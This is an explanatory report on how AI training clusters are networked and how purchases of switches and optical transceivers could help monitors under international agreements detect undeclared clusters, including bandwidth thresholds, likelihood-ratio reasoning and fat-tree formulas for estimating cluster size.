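# Optical transceivers and network switches as evidence of AI training clusters

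## How AI chips are networked and why the equipment might reveal a cluster

An AI training cluster is a group of accelerators that work together on one model and exchange data over a very fast network. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Switches and optical transceivers make up much of the network. A switch forwards data between machines. A transceiver is a plug-in module, roughly the size of a finger, that converts electrical signals to light and back at one end of a fiber. A large cluster needs many of both, and their suppliers keep records of orders and often ship across borders.

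Suppose that an international agreement requires its parties to report their large clusters, and a monitor learns that a buyer has ordered thousands of fast switches and a few hundred thousand transceivers. The monitor would need to find out whether the buyer is building a training cluster and, if so, whether anyone has reported it. Undeclared clusters, meaning those that the agreement covers but nobody has reported, are hard to find by other means. The research organization Epoch AI has searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the world's large AI data centers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the sites it identified house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of the unlocated chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, since Epoch lists only sites large and visible enough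 to confirm from public sources, but there are more than enough of them to supply a hidden cluster.

### Why training needs a fast network

One AI chip cannot hold a large model, let alone train it in a reasonable time. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and the memory needed to train a model of that size at up to 10.8 terabytes. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much data would take up to 135 of them. Developers use far more chips than that to finish training within months. According to the same analysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

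Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After every step, the chips add up their gradients, the corrections to the parameters that each has computed, to keep all copies identical, which creates comparatively little network traffic.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across several chips. No chip can finish a layer alone, so the chips exchange partial results several times per layer. These exchanges require very high bandwidth and very short delays. In H100 clusters, developers commonly confine tensor parallelism to the eight chips of one server.

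In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers, passes its intermediate results to the chip with the next layers, and later receives gradients back. The chips exchange a lot of data this way, though less than in tensor parallelism.

Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") spread across different chips. Each piece of text passes through only a few experts, so every chip has to send its pieces of text to the chips that hold the right experts and collect the results. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may have to exchange data with any other.

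Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the bandwidth that data parallelism alone requires, using Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Meta trained this model largely with groups of 128 H100s, each group holding one copy. The model has 405 billion parameters and so 405 billion gradients. At two bytes each, a group must send about 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount in every training step. A step lasted 6.2 seconds, so the group needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For a group of the same size that only answers users' questions (inference), Scher and Thiergart allow 85 kilobytes per second of incoming text. The training group therefore receives about 1.5 million times as much data per second.

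Each of the 128 chips has to send about 6.3 gigabytes per step. A 400G link, which carries 400 billion bits per second, does that in about an eighth of a second. A 10G link would need five seconds, nearly as long as the step itself, and expensive chips would sit idle for that time unless the developer overlapped the transfer with computation.

Proposals to police training through the network, including *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, rely on this gap between training and inference. But the 85 kilobytes cover only what enters the group from outside. Inside the group, a large model also needs fast links to answer questions, so a fast network does not prove that a cluster is used for training. Developers can also reduce training traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that sharing gradients a hundredth as often and compressing them a hundredfold would cut it from 131 gigabytes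 per second to about 13 megabytes per second.

### Three networks in one data center

An AI data center has several networks, and purchases for each are evidence of different things. The scale-up network connects the accelerators within one server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in the later GB200 NVL72 rack. Patel and Nishball considered it perhaps the only network fast enough for tensor parallelism. The back-end network, or scale-out network, connects accelerators in different servers and racks, at about 400 gigabits per second per chip in the H100 generation, and carries most of the other training traffic. The front-end network is the ordinary data-center network, connecting servers to storage, users and the internet. During training it brings in data and sends out checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can restart after a failure.

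A monitor will care most about the back-end network. Every data center has a front-end network, and Nvidia's scale-up links largely come with the server or rack, but a buyer adds a back-end network to make many servers work as one machine.

The division between front-end and back-end networks is not strict, because some companies also use front-end equipment for training. Patel and Nishball report that Google uses its front-end network to connect groups of TPUs when a training run spans several of them, and has strengthened that network for this purpose. Another large firm, which they do not name, links separate back-end "islands" through front-end equipment because it is cheaper and already connects the buildings. A monitor who looked only for back-end purchases would miss some of the equipment that both firms use for training.

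### The parts, from network card to fiber

Data going from one server to another first passes through a network card. An H100 server typically has one card for each accelerator. A cable carries the data from the card to a switch. The specialized chip at the center of the switch, called the switch ASIC, reads the data's destination and sends the data out through the right port.

A fiber cable needs a transceiver at each end. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes the parts inside. When the module sends data, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signal, which has degraded between the switch chip and the front of the box, and a laser supplies the light to carry it. The laser uses indium phosphide because silicon tends to release energy as heat instead of light. When the module receives data, a photodetector turns the light into a faint current, and an amplifier boosts it until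 the DSP can read it. A small controller sets the laser, controls the DSP and communicates with the switch. The DSP accounts for about half of the module's power use.

At current speeds, an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-meter passive copper cable, which is one reason clusters don't use optics for every link. But as the data rate rises, symbols sent over copper blur into one another, and a stronger signal does not help. Patel and Nishball put the useful reach of copper in H100 clusters at under 3 meters, so copper is used within a rack and fiber between racks. Transceivers for multimode fiber reach about 50 meters, while single-mode transceivers reliably cover 500 meters to 2 kilometers but can cost two and a half times as much. Transceiver orders therefore mostly reflect links that leave a rack, and the type of module gives some indication of their length.

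Buyers of a back-end network also choose between two standards, InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand became established in supercomputing, and Nvidia is its dominant supplier. Ethernet is standard in ordinary data centers, and many companies make equipment for it. Nvidia also sells Spectrum-X, an Ethernet line for AI, and Broadcom sells Ethernet switch chips such as the Tomahawk 5. In 2024 Patel and Nishball found large customers using all of these. A big InfiniBand order is fairly direct evidence of some kind of computing cluster. An Ethernet order is much weaker evidence by itself, and a builder who wants to avoid notice can choose Ethernet.

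### How switches combine into a network

A switch has a limited number of ports at a given speed, called its radix. A hypothetical switch with four ports can connect at most four accelerators. A builder can connect eight by using six of these switches in two layers, or tiers. Each of the four lower switches connects to two accelerators and uses its other two ports to connect to the two upper switches. Because each lower switch has as many links going up as it has accelerators below, every accelerator can reach every other at full speed. Engineers call this arrangement a fat tree.

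The amount of switching equipment needed rises quickly as a cluster grows. Connecting 16 accelerators at full speed requires a third tier and 20 of the four-port switches. Eight-port switches could connect 32 accelerators with two tiers and 12 switches. A higher radix (more ports per switch) reduces the number of tiers needed, and therefore the number of transceivers on the links between them.

The other way to save is oversubscription, which means giving an upper tier less capacity than the tier below it. If each of the four lower switches serves three accelerators and has a single link up to one upper switch, five switches connect twelve accelerators. With this 3:1 oversubscription, each accelerator gets a third of its normal speed when all three under one switch send data elsewhere at once.

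Builders routinely oversubscribe their networks. Full speed between all the accelerators in a very large cluster would take four tiers of switches, and in 2024 Patel and Nishball knew of nobody who paid for it. Meta's design for up to 32,000 GPUs had eight islands with full speed inside each, connected by a top tier oversubscribed 7:1. Data parallelism can run across such a bottleneck because its traffic is lighter. The same order of switches can therefore serve quite different numbers of chips, depending on a design that a monitor may not know.

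### Where the idea stands in work on verification

Much of the research on finding hidden AI data centers focuses on physical signs. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data center on the seabed. Purchases also come up as evidence, but only briefly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, states most clearly that public statements and privately disclosed documents from data-center suppliers could help reveal hidden AI data centers. It notes that such centers have many specialized components besides AI chips, but its two sentences on the method don't mention switches or transceivers. The paper lists the method among supplementary mechanisms, which it considers too narrow to settle any verification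 question or too easy to evade. It still sees some use in them, because evasion can expose the evader in other ways. For example, a state that hides a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience building them, and someone there may talk. The same reasoning should apply to a buyer who splits transceiver orders among front companies, since each company adds people who know about the scheme.

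Import records might also reveal a cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments look for a surge in imports of GPUs "or other critical components" far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. That phrase would cover networking equipment, though the paper does not name it there. The paper foresees evasion through local chip manufacture or the use of older chips. Locally made transceivers would not appear in import records either. Human sources could fill some of the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes hardware vendors among the people whose interviews could reveal undeclared facilities.

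When these researchers mention network equipment, they mostly want to use it inside data centers that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues treat network cards, InfiniBand links and switches as places to tap traffic and compare it with what the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart would install equipment that limits groups of chips to about a megabit per second except when they load a model, which is enough for text but far too little for training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would instead check traffic on the link between the whole cluster and the outside world. Scher and Thiergart also call for monitoring the supply chain for this equipment, but they want to make sure that nobody has tampered with the approved slow cables.

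Scher and Thiergart also give a reason to doubt that monitors should look first at purchases of network equipment. A state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and train one model across many of them. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory than search for buildings. If that worked perfectly, a monitor would have little need to track transceiver orders. The orders are useful when chip tracking fails, because chips that were smuggled, made in an unmonitored factory, or acquired by a state before the agreement began still need a network.

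John Miller, a lobbyist for the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, has made that last point more bluntly than the verification researchers. He said in November 2026 that many cloud companies had already bought their AI chips, and that without optical transceivers to connect them those chips could "just sit there waiting around un-utilized" (Reuters, *Microsoft presses Trump admin to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech*, 2026). Miller was arguing against a proposed US ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers, so he had a strong reason to make the chips sound completely dependent on them.

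## Deciding what network speed marks a training cluster

Suppliers sell switches and transceivers by speed, so a monitor who obtains an order usually learns how fast the network will be. In 2023, that speed distinguished training from inference fairly well. It does so less well now because companies have begun to serve very large models from many servers at once, so inference can also need a fast back-end network. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have already written network speeds into their definitions of an AI cluster.

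### The thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order applied to machines in a single data center that were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second) and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

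The computing threshold excluded nearly everybody. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a buyer would have needed roughly 101,000 of them to reach it. Counting 8-bit operations instead halves that number. Using Nvidia's figures for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, halves it again, to about 25,000. The order did not specify which count to use.

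In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Its definition of a cluster raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, no longer required the machines to share a data center, and excluded sparse operations from the count. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. In November 2024 an entry of the same title in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal. The White House (2025) informed Congress that President Trump had revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025.

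Faster chips have since made 10²⁰ operations per second much easier to reach. Google's TPU 8t, a training chip announced in April 2026, performs 12.6 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reports that a single pod has 9,600 of these chips, which together exceed the threshold by about a fifth. Yet the same threshold would miss the cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. That cluster had 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing speed, and reached only about a 25th of 10²⁰ even at 8-bit precision.

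The network thresholds would exclude hardly any modern AI clusters, since H100 servers usually have 400 Gbit/s for each chip. They are also ambiguous, because "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" could refer to a single link, a server's total external bandwidth, or the bandwidth of each accelerator. A builder could stay under a per-link threshold by giving every chip two 200G links instead of one 400G link. Under a per-server threshold, eight chips sharing one 400G link would qualify with only 50 Gbit/s each.

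The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a far lower threshold. It covers any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore count even without a cable between them. Six TPU 8t chips would also count, because together they have slightly more memory than 16 H100s.

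The commentary on the draft explains that 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. The threshold separates homes from data centers and is not based on what training requires. The limit on cluster size is low so that secret training would be too slow. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount above which the draft bans a training run.

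Other lawmakers have left the network out of their definitions. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would identify an AI data center by its use, or by a power capacity above 20 megawatts together with either dense racks or liquid cooling.

### How much bandwidth a training run needs

None of these documents derives its network speed from what training requires. That requirement can be roughly estimated, though it depends heavily on the model. In Scher and Thiergart's example of Llama 3.1 405B, sharing the gradients takes only about 8 Gbit/s per chip if the transfer is spread evenly over each step. Other kinds of parallelism can add far more if their traffic leaves the server.

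Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, provide the inputs for a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. In each layer, the system sends every token (a short piece of text) to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers. It uses one byte per number on the way out and two bytes for the results on the way back. The traffic for one token in one layer is therefore

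9 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) bytes = 189,000 bytes.

Over 61 layers this comes to 11.5 megabytes per token. In training, the chips must also work backward through the layers to compute gradients. If this causes the same amount of traffic again, each token generates about 23 megabytes.

The faster the chips compute, the faster they have to send this data. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, so a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, can process 1,600 tokens per second. DeepSeek has reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion training tokens, which implies nearly the same rate. If one training step gives each chip 30,000 tokens, the step lasts about 19 seconds and the chip sends around 690 gigabytes. The chip would need 295 Gbit/s of network bandwidth to stay busy.

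This figure overstates the speed required of the back-end network. Some experts are in the same server as the chip that uses them, and DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink distributes it among the chips there. With four copies crossing the network instead of nine, the required speed falls to about 130 Gbit/s.

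Chips can compute while data travels, so a network is fast enough if the transfers take no longer than the computation. At 400 Gbit/s, they take much less time. At 100 Gbit/s, training would take at least 1.3 times as long, and the chips would be idle for about a quarter of the time. At 25 Gbit/s, they would be idle for four fifths of the time.

A company that pays market prices for its chips is unlikely to accept losing a quarter of their time, but a government hiding a training program might. For chips as fast as the H100, a threshold near 100 Gbit/s therefore makes more sense than one at 300 Gbit/s. A monitor should compare the threshold with the combined speed of all an accelerator's back-end links, so that no one can evade it by using many slower links. The threshold also has to rise with computing speed. A chip that processes twice as many tokens per second sends twice as much data,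 so any fixed number will soon be out of date.

### Where the speed does separate the two uses

Amazon's cloud offers a clean comparison because its Inferentia2 and Trainium chips have the same rated speed at 16-bit precision, but Amazon designed the first for inference and the second for training. The largest Inferentia2 machine has 12 chips and a 100 Gbit/s network connection, or about 8 Gbit/s per chip. The corresponding Trainium machine has 16 chips and 800 Gbit/s, or 50 Gbit/s per chip, and a later version has twice that. The training chips therefore have six to twelve times as much bandwidth each. If the executive order's threshold of "over 100" Gbit/s applies per machine, both Trainium machines exceed it and the Inferentia2 machine does not.

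The comparison is good evidence about 2023 models, most of which fitted on a single server for inference. Amazon has since marketed the next generation, Trainium2, for both training and inference.

Google's 2026 TPUs come in separate training and inference versions for the first time, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i. Google chose the bandwidth of Virgo, its new data-center network for TPUs, to meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models, according to its *Our eighth generation TPUs*. TechTarget reports that the 8t has four times the network bandwidth per chip of the previous generation. Virgo and Google's software can join more than a million 8t chips in several data centers into one training cluster, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

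But the inference version has fast links too. Google Cloud lists 19.2 trillion bits per second for the 8i's connections to neighboring chips, 48 times the speed of a 400G link. Google arranged these scale-up links to suit reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before they answer. A monitor who didn't separate scale-up from back-end links would mistake the 8i for a training chip. ITPro also reports that Virgo reduces delays for the 8i, so Google evidently uses the same network for both chips. An order for 8t chips therefore points to training more clearly than an order for Virgo equipment, which could be for training or inference.

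### Why inference clusters now have fast networks

Mixture-of-experts models have done the most to make network speed a less reliable marker of a training cluster. They cause much more network traffic than earlier models, according to ServeTheHome's report on Google's Hot Chips 2026 talk. This is true during inference as well as training, and DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines to serve its users.

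Zhao and colleagues calculate how quickly such a system could respond over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. The exchanges for one layer then take 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, so one can compute while the other communicates, which brings the time per layer to 242 microseconds. The total for 61 layers is 14.8 milliseconds per token, so no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second. With 25 Gbit/s links, the same calculation gives about four tokens per second, which would make a reasoning model very slow.

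The 67 tokens are a theoretical limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that real conversations are often much longer, and then the chips' computation takes most of the time. An operator might also accept slower answers to save money on the network. Still, a company that serves a model like this has a good commercial reason to buy 400G links, and a monitor could not dismiss that explanation.

Prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, may need even more bandwidth than training. It requires only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of training but causes half the expert traffic. A chip computing at the same speed as in the training estimate would have to send about 440 Gbit/s, or 200 Gbit/s if each token is limited to four servers. If prefill does need more bandwidth than training, no minimum network speed can single out training clusters.

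DeepSeek also runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines. After processing a prompt, the prefill machines send their stored intermediate results, the KV cache, to the decoding machines. Zhao and colleagues put the size of this cache at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token prompt therefore produces a cache of 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 for Llama. Moving the larger cache takes about a second over a 400G link and 41 seconds over a 10G link. Averaged over time, though, the transfers come to less than 3 Gbit/s per prefill chip. They are a reason to install a reasonably fast network but would not by themselves explain 400G for every accelerator.

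A fast back-end network could regain some of its value as evidence of training if most companies serve their models within larger scale-up networks. Zhao and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 1,200 tokens per second if the experts communicate inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. DeepSeek-V3 easily fits into such a rack, so its operator would need little bandwidth between racks. This doesn't apply to older eight-chip servers, because DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up more memory than eight H100s have.

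Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, makes it even harder to separate training from inference. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is technically inference. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but chips usually generate text far less efficiently than they train. If they generate at a tenth of their training efficiency, and the developer trains on each token once, generation takes up about three quarters of the chip time.

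In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text don't need a fast connection to the chips that train, because they mainly have to receive updated parameters. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter, sending a new copy every ten minutes requires 9 Gbit/s. If 32 chips hold the copy together, each receives less than 0.3 Gbit/s. Prime Intellect demonstrated this arrangement in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, for which contributors generated the text on machines spread across the internet. A project could have a small training cluster with a fast network and many more chips elsewhere that look like an ordinary inference service, so a monitor who counted only the chips on the fast network would underestimate the project's size.

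Many buyers will want one design for all their clusters. Chips that train a model this year can serve it next year, and a company that saved money on the back-end network would lose this option. Buyers who pay extra for the network are therefore partly paying for flexibility, whatever they first use the cluster for.

### Training over slow links

Developers can also train without the network that a monitor expects. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. The groups work separately for hundreds of steps, then combine their changes and continue from the result. The links between groups can be slow because they carry only this occasional exchange.

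Synchronizing less often greatly reduces the network speed needed between groups of chips. Suppose that groups of 128 H100s train Llama 3.1 405B and synchronize every 500 steps. At 6.2 seconds per step, that is about every 52 minutes. Each group has to send 810 gigabytes in that time, which takes 2.1 Gbit/s if the transfer runs in the background, or less than 0.02 Gbit/s per chip. The links between groups would be far below the executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s, but a dozen groups would together exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s, which applies to their combined speed.

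One of the largest public runs of this kind is Covenant-72B, from early 2026. Its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took around 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is nearly 50 times the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring training and about half its threshold for prohibiting it. INTELLECT-1, a similar run by Prime Intellect in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and used about an eighth as much computation.

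Covenant-72B took far less computation than the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 took about eight times as much, and the executive order's reporting threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, is about 200 times as much. Learning also tends to suffer as the number of separate copies grows, which limits how many groups a builder can add. But a government has better links and more reliable machines than volunteers on the internet, so it may be able to do more than the public record shows.

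Low-communication training does not remove all the evidence, because the chips within a group usually still need a fast network. Sixteen H100 servers that share one copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need switches and transceivers between them. A 72-chip rack, however, could hold a copy of this model and use only its scale-up links. A builder with enough of these racks could train across them with an ordinary front-end network and order hardly any back-end equipment. The racks would still leave evidence, but a monitor would have to look for it in orders for racks or chips.

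### How far a fast network should change a monitor's belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. Here it is the share of training clusters that have a fast back-end network divided by the share of inference clusters that have one. The monitor multiplies the prior odds that a cluster is used for training by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a monitor finds a large undeclared AI cluster and, before learning anything about its network, thinks there is a 30% chance the owner uses it mainly for training. "Fast" means at least 100 Gbit/s of back-end bandwidth per accelerator. The 30% and the first two columns below are assumptions, since nobody has published a survey of networks by use.

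| Training clusters with a fast network | Inference clusters with a fast network | Likelihood ratio | Chance of training if the network is fast | Chance of training if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% | 10% |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 38% | 20% |

The first row resembles the market in which Amazon designed its inference machines, where a fast network would have turned a modest suspicion into a strong one. The second row is a more reasonable guess for 2026. Prior odds of 3 to 7, multiplied by 1.9, become 5.7 to 7, or a 45% chance of training. That may justify asking the owner or looking more closely at satellite images, but hardly an accusation. If nearly all inference operators buy fast networks, as in the third row, a monitor will learn almost nothing from the speed.

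These numbers compare only two uses of AI chips. A monitor who has seen an order for transceivers but doesn't know whether the buyer has any accelerators must also consider buyers outside AI, and would need a different ratio. Whether the monitor needs to distinguish training from serving also depends on the agreement. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of this size would be a violation whether its owner used it to train models or to serve them.

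For owners who aren't hiding anything, a slow network is more informative than a fast one. In the second row, it reduces the chance of training from 30% to 4%, because hardly anyone chooses to train a large model on a slow network. The last row assumes that some owners deliberately use low-communication methods to avoid notice. Finding no fast network then leaves a one-in-five chance of training, which is too high for the monitor to close the case.

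## Working out cluster size from counts of transceivers and switches

A monitor who has reason to think that an order is for a fast back-end network can then estimate how many accelerators the network will connect. In a network built to a standard plan, each accelerator needs a fixed number of switch ports and transceivers, so the monitor can calculate the number of accelerators from a count of either. Most such calculations start from the formulas for a full fat tree, although many real clusters use more or fewer parts than those formulas predict.

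### Switches in a full fat tree

The two-tier example with four-port switches works the same way for switches with k ports. Each lower switch (a leaf) serves k/2 accelerators and has one link to each of k/2 upper switches (the spines). A spine has k ports and can therefore serve k leaves. The largest two-tier network has

k × k/2 = k²/2 accelerators and k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches.

Nvidia's InfiniBand switches for the H100 have 64 ports at 400 Gbit/s. In two tiers, 96 of these switches can connect up to 2,048 accelerators.

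To go further, a builder arranges the switches in k groups called pods. Each pod has k/2 leaves and k/2 spines and serves k²/4 accelerators. A third tier of k²/4 core switches joins the pods, with one link from every core switch to every pod. The total is

k × k²/4 = k³/4 accelerators and k² + k²/4 = 5k²/4 switches.

*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the same counts. A three-tier network of 64-port switches can connect 65,536 accelerators with 5,120 switches.

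Few builders stop exactly at these maximum sizes, so the number of ports per accelerator is more useful. A full fat tree with L tiers has L links per accelerator: one from the accelerator to its leaf switch, one from leaf to spine, and so on. The first link uses one switch port and each of the others uses two, for a total of 2L−1 switch ports per accelerator. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) uses this rule to estimate the cost of a two-tier network as the number of connected machines times three times the price of a port, and notes that the multiplier rises to five with a third tier. If all ports are in use, a cluster of N accelerators needs N × (2L−1)/k k-port switches.

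### From ports to transceivers

If all links are optical, each accelerator accounts for 2L link ends that need a transceiver, one at the server and 2L−1 at switches. But one module can serve more than one end. In Nvidia's 400G networks, an 800G module in a switch serves two 400G ports, so each accelerator needs one 400G module at the server and (2L−1)/2 of the 800G modules at the switches.

| Tiers | Largest network, 64-port switches | Largest network, 128-port switches | Switch ports per accelerator | Switch-end 800G modules per accelerator |
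|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 524,288 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 34 million | 7 | 3.5 |

The last column is an optics ratio, the number of transceivers per accelerator. It covers only the back-end network and only the switch end.

### Nvidia's H100 design

Nvidia publishes reference designs that many buyers follow. For 1,024 H100s, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches, for a total of 48. The 2,048-GPU version has 96 switches. The 4,096-GPU version needs a third tier and has 320 switches, and the largest version, with 16,384 GPUs, has 1,280. The formula gives exactly these four totals.

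The transceivers match too, at least in the switches. Nvidia's *Major Components*, a parts list for the same network with the later H200 chip, has 1,536 switch-end modules, or 1.5 for each of 1,024 accelerators. (The cluster has only 1,016, because Nvidia leaves out one server to make room for the machines that manage the network.)

The list has 508 modules at the server end instead of 1,016 (one per GPU), because each of Nvidia's server-end modules has two ports and serves two GPUs. Patel and Nishball describe the same reduction at Microsoft and OpenAI, where a different network card cuts the server-end modules in a cluster of about 100,000 H100s from 98,304 to 49,152. A monitor should therefore count server-end ports rather than modules.

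Even a correct count of ports can give the wrong number of accelerators, because some accelerators share a port. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The cluster has two joined networks, each with 40 leaves, 20 spines and 800 ports, as the formula predicts for 40-port switches. But DeepSeek connected each eight-GPU server through a single port. A monitor who assumed one port per GPU would have concluded that the 120 switches could serve at most 1,600 GPUs, less than a sixth of the real number.

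### Newer systems

The next generation of Nvidia's InfiniBand switches has 144 ports at 800 Gbit/s. By the formula, 216 of these switches in two tiers can connect 10,368 accelerators, and a table in Nvidia's reference design for the B300 (2025) lists the same configuration.

The parts list for the newer Rubin NVL8, also titled *Major Components*, covers 4,608 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. It includes 100 switches, slightly more than the formula's 96. There are 4,608 server-end 800G modules and about 6,900 switch-end modules, each of which serves two 800G ports and carries 1.6 Tbit/s (trillion bits per second). The switch-end ratio is still 1.5 because Nvidia doubled the speed of both the links and the modules. This ratio requires correcting an apparent misprint. Nvidia lists 2,034 modules for the leaf ports that face the servers, but 4,608 links at two per module require 2,304.

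The GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in a rack, needs three switch-end 800G modules per GPU. Each GPU has 800 Gbit/s of back-end bandwidth, which Nvidia splits into two 400G links to two separate, identical networks called planes. Each plane needs 1.5 switch-end modules per GPU. For 576 GPUs, Nvidia's *Appendix B* lists 1,728 switch-end modules, or three per GPU, and 576 server-end modules. A design for larger GB300 clusters from the network equipment maker Cisco (2026) has the same switch-end ratio up to 4,608 GPUs. Above that, Cisco adds a third tier of switches, and the ratio rises to five.

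A monitor who adds up bandwidth instead of counting modules doesn't need a separate ratio for each product. In a full fat tree with L tiers, the combined speed of all switch-end modules is 2L−1 times the combined network speed of the accelerators. With two tiers, an H100 at 400 Gbit/s needs 1.2 Tbit/s of switch-end optics. A GPU in a GB300 or Rubin NVL8 system needs 2.4 Tbit/s, whether that comes from three 800G modules or one and a half 1.6T modules.

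The switch-end optics needed per GPU will probably double again with Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, the rack has 144 back-end ports at 800 Gbit/s for 72 GPUs, so each GPU would need 4.8 Tbit/s. The same transceiver order could therefore serve four times as many H100s as Vera Rubin GPUs. If the monitor doesn't know which accelerators the buyer has, the estimate will be uncertain by a factor of four, even before accounting for uncertainty about the network's design.

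### How more ports per switch change a large cluster

Three tiers of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 accelerators, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a fourth tier. It would have about 10,900 switches and 350,000 switch-end 800G modules. With 128-port switches, three tiers are enough, and the cluster would need only 3,900 switches and 250,000 modules. That is 100,000 fewer transceivers for the same number of accelerators at the same speed.

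A builder can also get more ports by dividing existing ones. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s can serve as one with 128 ports at 400 Gbit/s or, if the hardware allows, 256 at 200 Gbit/s. The builder has to split each accelerator's connection in the same way and run each part to its own plane. Nvidia's *Networking Physical Topologies* gives the larger number of ports as one reason for using two planes.

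*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) estimates the savings for a far larger cluster. A full fat tree would need four tiers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between switches, which by the formulas above correspond to 800,000 accelerators and 64-port switches. Using several planes of 256-port switches would reduce the tiers to three and, by the paper's estimate, save about a third of the switches and of the links between them.

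Future switches may remove another tier. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch has 512 lanes of 200 Gbit/s. If a builder used every lane as a port, two tiers could connect 131,072 accelerators in each plane, so a cluster of 100,000 would have the two-tier ratio. However, Nvidia builds the optics into this switch, so orders for plug-in modules would not include any for the switch ends of links.

### Why published ratios differ

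Published ratios of transceivers to GPUs vary widely. *How Many Optical Modules Do A100, H100, and GH200 AI Clusters*, an article on the Chinese industry blog Architects' Tech Alliance, gives ratios from 1.5 to 11.5. Most of these are defensible, but they are based on counts of different things.

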